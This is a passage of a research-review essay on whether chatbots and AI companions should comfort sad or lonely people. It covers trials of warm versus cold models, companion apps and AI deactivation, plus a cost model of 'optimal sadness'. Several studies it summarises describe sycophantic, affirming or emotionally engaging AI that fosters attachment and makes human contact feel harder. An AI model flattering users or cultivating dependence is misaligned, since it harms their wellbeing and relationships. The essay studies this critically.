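The researchers controlled how friendly the AI was with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the pattern made the model joke, claim to have feelings and express interest in a relationship with the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They made five versions this way and randomly assigned people to a version and to discussing either emotional and personal topics or British politics. They gave only some of the models a memory of earlier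 conversations.

| Outcome | Warm models compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 | The lift faded with warm models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warm models |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warm models |
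| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) | Measured before and after |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured before and after |

*The first five rows are in percentage points of each scale. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness and social connection.*

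People who talked to a warm AI grew more attached to it while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of all participants came to want their AI more and like it less over the month. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model rather than a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 for people who had emotional conversations with a warm model, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. "Wanting" here meant feeling sad when a conversation ended, so this pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction.

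People preferred a moderate level of warmth, close to that of commercial models released in 2025, and they liked warmth most in the first sessions. A developer who trained a model on first-day ratings would overestimate how much people will like its warmth a month later.

The confidence intervals for health are narrow, so any benefit or harm from a month of talking to a warm AI was, on average, no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. People with a warm AI did not end up lonelier or less connected than people with a cold one, which counts against any strong version of Bloom's worry, at least over four weeks. But everyone in the main trial talked to an AI, so the result doesn't show how talking to an AI compares with not talking to one.

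In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. People who had discussed emotional topics with an AI for four weeks had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who had discussed politics did slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so this comparison is weak. Within the main trial, where they did assign topics at random, people who discussed emotional topics also ended up slightly worse than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Talking daily about one's troubles with a general-purpose AI therefore seems to do little for emotional health, even though it is pleasant at first.

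*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises a trial of similar length by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people used text or voice versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. People who used it longer had worse outcomes, as did people who were lonelier at the start. The heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt they socialised less. Voice users did better than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT.

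These results don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse off. Every participant used it, and people partly chose how long to talk, so those who were already struggling may have talked more. The voice result is also weaker than it looks. The type of model may have changed how long people talked, in which case comparing only people with equal usage would undo some of the randomisation. The most useful finding may be that a small number of users account for much of the emotional conversation.

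### A random student against a supportive chatbot

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li 2025, published in a journal in 2026) directly compared a chatbot with human company. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 students in their first term at university to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student chosen at random, chatting with an AI called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal.

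According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another person were less lonely after two weeks. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in the journal, so Sam relieved their distress without changing the loneliness behind it. This is part of what Bloom predicted. But the chatbot users ended up about as lonely as the journal writers, so the study provides no evidence that the relief kept them from becoming less lonely.

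Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kindness can't explain its failure. Li suggests that people also need to give support. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam, and someone who has cheered up a homesick classmate may feel that they matter. Students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the habit after the study ended.

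De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could have biased the result in favour of people. A fairer trial would give Sam a memory and have the students start texting without meeting first. De Freitas also notes that another student might introduce someone to more people. This helps explain the result more than it casts doubt on it, because meeting people is one of the reasons to have friends.

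### Systems that teach skills or prompt contact

Other trials had better results with systems that did more than chat. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an app called Flourish with 486 students at three US colleges over six weeks. Half got the app, and the rest went on a waiting list. Users report how they feel, then talk to a chatbot called Sunnie, which suggests an activity such as journaling, taking a walk, paying someone a compliment or having a deeper conversation with a friend. Its designers wanted the app to encourage contact with other people, not only with the AI.

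By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than students without it. They also gained more in belonging and resilience. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster in the group with the app. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change. So in this trial an AI seems to have helped people without making them less sad. Bloom would have little to object to, because the app left the unpleasant signal alone and suggested ways to act on it.

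The gains may be smaller than they look. Most of the main tests gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none of the gains would pass a standard correction for chance findings if we treat the study's twelve main outcomes as separate tests. Students on a waiting list also know they are getting nothing, which can affect their answers. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app, and a third, De Freitas, advised it and owned shares in it. The others, who recruited the students and collected the data, had no such ties.

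The Flourish students were mostly well, so the app had little illness to treat. Bloom describes a trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used Therabot, a chatbot built to provide therapy, for several weeks. Their symptoms improved more than those of people who received no treatment, and many came to feel that Therabot cared about them and was working with them. The comparison with an untreated group accounts for natural recovery, but it can't show whether the therapy techniques helped or whether any regular, kind attention would have helped as much. We also don't know how Therabot compares with a human therapist.

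Therabot's result is still the most important for people who are ill, because they have the least to lose from relief. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) also cites evidence that clinical chatbots reduce depression and distress, though the chatbots' long-term effects remain uncertain.

In a trial from November 2026, Ye, Chen and colleagues (*GenAI-DBT*, 2026) divided 45 students between a general chatbot, a plain website and an AI that taught mindfulness exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that helps people manage strong emotions. Students kept to the programme in 71% of weeks with the specialised AI, 53% with the website and 42% with the general chatbot. Students who used the specialised AI also became more positive in their language than those who used the general chatbot. These figures are rough because there were so few students, and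 more positive language doesn't necessarily mean better health. Ye and colleagues say that the trial does not establish clinical efficacy.

| System | What it did | Comparison group | Mood or symptoms | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm models (Kirk and colleagues) | Friendly conversation | Colder conversation | A brief lift that faded | No difference |
| Sam (Li) | Supportive conversation | A daily journal | Less negative mood after chats | No difference |
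| Flourish (Cachia and colleagues) | Conversation, exercises and prompts to contact people | A waiting list | More positive feelings, no fewer negative ones | Fell slightly faster |
| Therabot (Bloom) | Therapy | No treatment | Symptoms improved | – |

The table is consistent with the idea that AI helps when it gives people something to do after the conversation ends, but the systems that did well also had the easiest comparisons. Flourish and Therabot were only compared with doing nothing, while Kirk's warm models were compared with another AI. The choice of comparison can't explain the whole difference in results, because Sam's users were no less lonely at the end than at the start. The best test, which nobody seems to have run yet, would give two groups the same chatbot and have it suggest contact with other people in only one of them.

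### What happens when people stop using AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the most common assistants.

The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who gave up AI would be less lonely about 53% of the time. They also met more people in person, felt better supported, and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their general mood did not change at any point.

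This is weaker support for Bloom than it seems, because most participants weren't using ChatGPT for comfort. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they lost access, some asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. So AI may reduce contact just by removing everyday reasons to talk to people. If so, making AI less comforting would not solve the problem. It might help more if an AI that drafted a student's essay plan also suggested comparing it with a classmate's.

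The study has some weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, and may have made a special effort to see people or to report that they had. The study included only people willing to abstain for $40 a week. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropouts, but no adjustment can fully correct for people leaving for unrecorded reasons.

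### Whether comfort reduces effort with other people

The closest test of Bloom's mechanism is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 592 people named a person they would normally ask for advice about a problem, then discussed the problem with either an AI that affirmed their views or a neutral one. Compared with the neutral group, those with the affirming AI felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to have to work harder to make the other person understand them (by 0.18). This is roughly what Bloom fears, because the conversation met some of the need that would have sent them to a friend and made talking to the friend seem harder.

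Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked regularly with the affirming AI became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social life than people who talked to the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent as much time with other people as before. Habits may change more slowly than attitudes, so three weeks may have been too short to detect a change. Still, the best evidence so far is against the prediction that affirming AI makes people withdraw.

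Longer studies have linked companion use to less contact with other people, but they are not experiments. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were then using it more intensively, or telling it more about themselves, spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and the researchers measured both companion use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so we can't tell which changed first. For example, someone might start talking to Character.AI more because their friends have moved away.

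AI can also prompt people to act. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 UK adults, some of whom discussed a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who did, 75% later reported following its advice. Their wellbeing did not improve as a result, so the advice may have been too minor to matter, or not very good. But people who readily follow an AI's advice might also ring a friend if it suggested that.

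### People who have nobody to call

Bloom's exception follows from the rule for the care worker that any relief is a gain if acting could not succeed. An 88-year-old woman who has outlived her friends and can't leave her flat may have almost no chance of finding company, so she loses almost nothing by being comforted.

There is little direct evidence on people like her. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used Amazon's voice assistant for three months. Their loneliness fell a little, and more so among those whose device had a screen. One man used the screen to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time, which is a good outcome that came from his niece rather than from an artificial companion.

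Researchers disagree about whether isolated people are the ones AI companions help most or harm most. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which companions were highly useful to such people, and other research in which heavy, dependent use made loneliness worse, particularly for those who already lacked strong human support. De Freitas worries that older people who have lost family or pets may miss having someone to look after, and so find it harder to leave a companion that acts hurt or needy. But Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, thinks AI companions could be valuable for isolated elderly people, because they have fewer chances than the students to meet others.

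It is also hard to know whether someone has no prospect of company. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and reduced their loneliness. The woman in the flat could join such a programme even if she knows nobody. Bloom would answer that there isn't enough money or staff to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener. For many people that is true, so her prospects depend partly on what her town provides. An AI that keeps her company could also look for a local phone service and offer to sign her up. A trial that offered people in her position an AI companion, regular phone calls or both would settle much of this disagreement.

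### What nobody has measured

The trials measured how people felt after using AI much more than what they did. A few counted time spent with others, but hardly any recorded whether people whose distress had eased did less about its cause. After talking to Sam, the student might sleep better and then either skip the welcome party or finally have the energy to go, and the two-week average for loneliness would not show which. The trials also did not follow anyone with a failing business or an unfair rota to find out whether comfort delayed a decision.

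The experiments also lasted six weeks at most, with follow-ups a few weeks later. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 people a year after a five-week study in which some participants used AI daily for social and emotional purposes. Neither they nor the other participants had become more dependent during the study. A year later, people who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI had more trouble controlling their use, mainly if they now used it to manage their feelings. But the questionnaire on problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety as one of the problems, and this overlap may explain part of the link.

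Researchers could test Bloom's prediction more directly without waiting a year. They could recruit people who have recently moved to a new city and randomly switch an AI companion on or off for them each evening. The next day, each person would record whether they had invited anyone out, accepted an invitation or started a conversation. If relief reduces effort, people should do these things less often after evenings with the companion. The researchers could then repeat the test with a version that ends each conversation by asking whom the person might contact tomorrow.

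## How much sadness to remove

How much sadness an AI should remove depends on how much harm the sadness does and how much it prevents. A shop owner who felt no sadness at all might stop worrying about the accounts, but without any comfort the owner could be much more miserable than the problem requires.

### The best level of a feeling that comes in degrees

The rule for false alarms covers responses that either happen or don't. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse (2005) adds a rule for responses that vary in strength, such as coughing, fever and anxiety. Someone with a chest infection probably benefits a good deal from coughing twice an hour. Coughing four times an hour uses twice the energy but is unlikely to do twice as much good. The best rate minimises the sum of the harm from coughing and the remaining harm from the infection.

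We can treat sadness in the same way. Let s be how sad the owner is about the shop, from 0 to 10. Let a be the cost of each point of sadness, b the harm the owner would suffer without any sadness, and k how well sadness prevents that harm. Then

total cost = as + b·e^(−ks)

Each extra point of sadness costs a, and prevents less harm than the point before it. The total is lowest when the next bit of sadness would cost exactly as much as it saves, which gives

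best level = ln(bk/a)/k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If bk is no greater than a, even the first bit of sadness costs more than it saves, so the best level is zero. The table uses k = 0.5.

| Case | a | b | Best level | Total cost at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 20 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Each point of sadness costs twice as much | 2 | 20 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| Much less is at stake | 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
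| Both changes together | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |

These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured a, b or k for sadness, and Nesse notes that even for an animal fleeing a predator, the harm from not fleeing is hard to estimate. The formula can show whether the best level of sadness rises or falls when circumstances change, but an AI can't use it to calculate how sad a particular person should be.

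In the starting case, the sadness scores 4.6 for badness and the remaining harm scores only 2. So a feeling can be at the best level even when it seems worse than the problem it protects against.

The effect of k is less obvious. If sadness is bad at preventing harm, with k at 0.1, the best level rises to 6.9, because it takes more sadness to make a difference. But this only cuts the total cost from 20 to 16.9. If k is 0.05 or less, the best level is zero. The owner's k could easily be this low, because there is so little evidence that low mood helps people give up the right goals.

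### Why evolution's best level may be too high

The values in the formula depend on whether we want the best level of sadness for reproduction or for the owner. For reproduction, harms such as wasted energy and lost friends count, but the suffering has no weight of its own. If the owner counts the suffering as well, and it is as bad as all the other harms of sadness combined, a doubles and the best level falls from 4.6 to 3.2.

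The stakes can also differ. Part of the owner's low mood may be shame at falling behind a rival. An ancestor who fell behind could have lost a mate as a result. If the owner cares about only a fifth of what mattered for natural selection, b falls from 20 to 4. With both changes, the best level is zero.

Some sadness could also be worth more to a person than its role in natural selection would suggest. A woman of 75 may care intensely about finishing a history of her village, which will have no effect on how many descendants she leaves. Disappointment with a bad chapter could help her by making her rewrite it.

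A person's sadness can also miss the best level. In the starting case, being three points below it adds 4.0 to the total cost, while being three points above it adds only 1.4. Nesse argues that when too weak a response does more harm than too strong a one, natural selection will favour a somewhat stronger response than would otherwise be best. Nesse and Schulkin make a similar argument about pain. So even a healthy person will often be sadder than a situation requires, and an AI could often relieve some of that sadness safely.

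### How practical help changes the answer

Suppose an AI goes through the accounts with the owner every month, and this alone prevents 80% of the harm. A given level of sadness still prevents the same share of the harm that is left, but that is now 4 points instead of 20, so the best level of sadness falls from 4.6 to 1.4. If the AI's help prevents 90% of the harm, the best level is zero.

| What the AI provides | Owner's sadness | Total cost |
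|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Comfort only | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| Help with the accounts only | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Both | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The same amount of comfort makes the owner worse off without the help and better off with it. Nesse similarly advises doctors that blocking one of the body's defences is safer when other defences provide enough protection.

The help prevents harm only if the owner acts on it. If the owner does so only half the time, the help prevents 40% of the harm, and the best level is 3.6. An AI should therefore check that the owner has acted on the figures before treating the sadness as unnecessary.

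### Whether the happiest people do best

Researchers have studied whether people can be too happy to do well, though they haven't directly measured the best level of sadness. *The optimum level of well-being* (Oishi, Diener and Lucas, 2007) analysed life satisfaction ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, from 118,519 people in 96 countries and regions. People who answered 8 or 9 had the highest incomes, the most education and the most political involvement. Those who answered 10 did the most volunteering and were at least as likely as anyone else to be in a stable relationship.

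Studies that followed people over time found the same pattern for income. Noba's *Optimal Levels of Happiness*, a later summary by Oishi, describes students who rated their own cheerfulness when they started college in 1976. Nineteen years later, those who had said "above average" earned an average of $66,144, about $3,500 more than those who had rated themselves in the top 10% ($62,681) and about $11,800 more than those in the bottom 10% ($54,318).

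These results only weakly support leaving people sad. Someone who rates their life 8 out of 10 is doing well and may rarely feel low. Ambitious people may also be less content and better paid, in which case making them happier would not necessarily reduce their income. Oishi suggests that complete satisfaction may stop people from pursuing new challenges, but calls this speculation and says that happiness rarely does harm.

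Other tests have had mixed results. *Optimal Levels of Happiness* (Biswas-Diener and Wiese, 2018) describes a study in which the students with the best grades were happy but also had some negative emotions. In semesters when negative emotions were below average, the happiest students got lower grades than less happy ones. Another study linked entrepreneurs' positive emotions to an eventual decline in their firms' performance, especially in small firms. This is a reason for some caution about the shop owner. But a 2002 study of 72 people with unusually positive feelings found little sign that they were more aggressive or deceived themselves.

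The largest test followed 908,096 US soldiers for up to about four years, during which 12.6% won an award for performance or heroism. Soldiers with more positive feelings at the start were more likely to win one, and this held across the whole scale. Negative feelings were scored from 1 (never) to 5 (most of the time). The soldiers most likely to win an award scored about 1.3, while the average was 2.2. Commanders may prefer to reward cheerful soldiers, and army orders and deadlines could motivate soldiers in place of bad feelings. Still, if there is a best level of negative feeling for performance at work, it seems to be low, and most of these soldiers were above it.

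### Severity and who suffers most

Severe sadness probably does more harm per point than mild sadness, although the formula treats every point as equally harmful. *Subjective Well-Being among Primary Health Care Patients* compared patients' satisfaction with life on a scale from 5 to 35. The average was 25.1 for patients without depression, 21.0 for mild depression, 15.4 for severe depression, and 8.9 for extremely severe depression, with the largest drop between the last two groups. These figures compare different people at one time, and someone can be dissatisfied but still function. But depressed workers also lose several more productive hours a week than other workers, so severe low mood seems to harm both satisfaction and functioning.

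If each point of sadness above 6 harms the owner by 3 instead of 1, the best level is still 4.6, but lowering the owner's sadness from 9 to 4.6 produces a gain of 8.6 instead of 2.6.

How long people feel bad also matters. Kahneman and Krueger (2006) asked 909 working women in Texas to describe their day in episodes, and counted an episode as unpleasant if the strongest feeling in it was negative. The third of women with the most signs of depression spent 31% of their time in unpleasant episodes, compared with 13% for the third with the fewest. *Sad, blue, or depressed days, health behaviors and health-related quality of life* (Kobau, Safran and colleagues, 2004) noted that less was known about the burden of milder sadness than about that of mood disorders.

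A small share of people also bear much of the misery. In the Texas study, 10% of the women accounted for 38% of the unpleasant time. The study covered only one day for each woman, so some of them may just have been having a bad day. A US survey that asks about the past month largely avoids this problem. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* reports that between 1993 and 2022, respondents averaged 3.46 days a month on which their mental health was not good. 68% reported no such days, and 5.3% reported 30. That 5.3% accounted for about 46% of the bad days.

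The average has since risen, to 4.93 bad days a month in 2024, according to KFF's *Average Number of Poor Mental Health Days*. That year, 15.6% of adults had at least 14 bad days a month, according to America's Health Rankings, so they must have had at least 44% of all bad days. The survey doesn't measure how bad each day was. If people who feel bad every day also feel worse on each of those days, their share of the misery is larger than their share of the bad days.

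An AI that halved the bad days of the worst-off 5.3% would remove about 23% of all bad days. It would have to cut everyone else's bad days by 43% to remove as many. The worst-off may be harder to help, since some will have constant pain or nowhere safe to live. But they also have the most to gain, and a sad evening is unlikely to do them much good if all their other evenings are sad too.

### Five questions in order

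An AI can't estimate a, b and k during a conversation, but it can ask questions to learn roughly how large they are.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is there danger? | Get help first | Go on to the next question |
| Can the cause be changed? | Help to change it | Relief is unlikely to prevent useful action |
| Is the feeling accurate? | Don't argue with it | Correct the mistake, gently |
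| Is it still prompting anything? | Leave room for it, or replace what it does | Relieve it more freely |
| Does the person want to feel less of it? | Offer relief | Respect that, unless there is danger |

The AI should consider danger first, because a mistake about it could be fatal. This includes both what the sadness might lead to, such as suicide, and what might be causing it, such as a violent partner. The AI should next consider whether the cause can be changed, because that affects how much harm comfort could do. It may have to consider this together with accuracy, since people are often wrong about what they can change.

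The fourth question separates a feeling that is still useful from one that was useful but no longer is. A month of dread may have made the owner book a meeting with the bank. Once the meeting is booked and the papers are ready, the dread is probably no longer useful.

What the person wants comes last because the earlier answers help them decide, not because it matters least. Some theories of wellbeing give great weight to a person's own view, and any of them can allow that the person knows things about their life that the AI doesn't. The AI shouldn't go through the list question by question, since it will often learn most of the answers by listening.

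### Four people

A teacher with severe depression has been off work for two months. She hardly eats and tells an AI that her pupils are better off without her. The AI should ask her directly whether she is thinking of suicide. If she is, it should help her contact a crisis line or emergency services and someone who can be with her. If she isn't, she still needs to see a doctor soon, and the AI could help her make the appointment.

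Her depression may have begun with a real problem at school, but she is now too ill to deal with it. Her belief about her pupils is probably wrong, and the illness is keeping her from acting rather than prompting her to act. Treatment should therefore relieve as much of the depression as it safely can. Nesse, who has long argued that bad feelings evolved because they were useful, warns clinicians not to withhold treatment because they believe a simplified version of that theory. The problem at school can wait until she is better, or a colleague can take it up for her.

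If a man's wife died last week, an AI should first find out whether he is eating, whether anyone is with him and whether he has thought of ending his life. If he is safe, the AI has no reason to aim for any particular amount of grief. Nobody can undo the death, and his grief reflects a real loss. Grief may also be helping him learn that she is gone, but an AI can't tell how much.

The AI can do more about the worries that come with grief than about the grief itself. A grieving man may not know how to pay for the funeral, or may lie awake wondering whether he should have called the ambulance sooner. The AI can help him work out how to pay, and can encourage him to ask the doctor whether an earlier call would have made a difference rather than assure him that it wouldn't have. If he wants a night off from grieving, a film is fine. If he is still barely coping after many months, the AI should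 suggest treatment.

The care worker with the unpredictable shifts has a bad job but isn't in danger. Her contract entitles her to two weeks' notice, and her anger is justified. The AI should help her write the complaint, and calm her enough to do it if she is too upset. Once she has sent it, she needs her anger less, and the AI can help her relax while she waits for an answer. If her manager refuses, she may need some of that anger to look for another job, though a list of vacancies may help more.

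A retired man lies awake worrying that he will lose his £30,000 savings if his bank fails, although deposit insurance covers all of it. The AI can ask which bank he uses, show him the official rules and explain how he would get the money back. If he then stops worrying and sleeps, he is no worse off, because his savings were already protected.

But he may be worrying about his boiler the next night and his pension the night after. More facts are then unlikely to solve the problem, and answering every worry could teach him to ask for reassurance. The AI should point out the pattern and suggest treatment for anxiety. It should still take a new worry seriously if, for example, he says someone phoned and asked him to move his savings to a "safe account".

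### Consent and mistakes

People who ask an AI for a recipe haven't agreed to let it manage their mood. Their agreement should be more explicit when they can't see what the AI is doing. The care worker can check a clause of her contract and disagree with the AI about what it means, but she may never notice if the AI steers her away from the subject of work for a month. The AI should ask her before making distraction or reassurance a habit, and tell her if it thinks the habit is keeping her from the complaint.

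She could also give the AI instructions in advance, such as to ask about the complaint if she hasn't mentioned it for two weeks, and she must be able to change her mind. An AI needs permission to contact a person's sister, except perhaps in an emergency. It can tell the person that it is worried about them, or urge them to get help, without permission.

Even with consent, an AI will sometimes misjudge how someone feels. Suppose it knows the owner's best level of sadness is 4.6, but its errors leave them three points above or below it, equally often. The total harm then averages 9.3. If the AI aims for 6.3 instead, the average falls to 8.3, because too little sadness does more harm than too much in this example. If asking the owner a few more questions cut its errors to one point either way, and it adjusted its aim to match, the average would be 6.8.

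Too much of a useful response can also be far more dangerous than too little. Nesse gives the example of fever, which can cause seizures above a certain level. Severe depression is similar because it can lead to suicide. An AI that is unsure how someone feels therefore has a reason to leave ordinary sadness alone, but no reason to delay getting help for someone who may be severely depressed.

### One policy for millions of people

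If an AI calms 10 million people and misses a serious danger in one case in 10,000, it fails 1,000 people. Its maker might see only the millions of conversations that went well. Nesse warns doctors that even after many safe prescriptions, blocking a defence may not be safe for the next patient, and the same is true of comforting people.

Thousands of counsellors also make different mistakes, so some of their clients do better than others, and people can learn from the differences. If one AI leaves everyone three points too cheerful, there may be nobody to compare them with. A company can reduce this risk by having its AI ask everyone the same questions instead of aiming for the same mood in everyone. The teacher, the widower, the care worker and the retired man would then get different amounts of relief from the same policy.

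The company could also test the policy with adult volunteers who are not in danger. It could randomly vary how soon the AI moves from comforting them to discussing their problem, and how much practical help it gives. Months later, the company could compare how they feel and whether they have dealt with the problem. If people who got more comfort dealt with their problems just as often, the AI could safely relieve more sadness. If they did so less often, but practical help offset the drop, the company would know to have the AI provide both.
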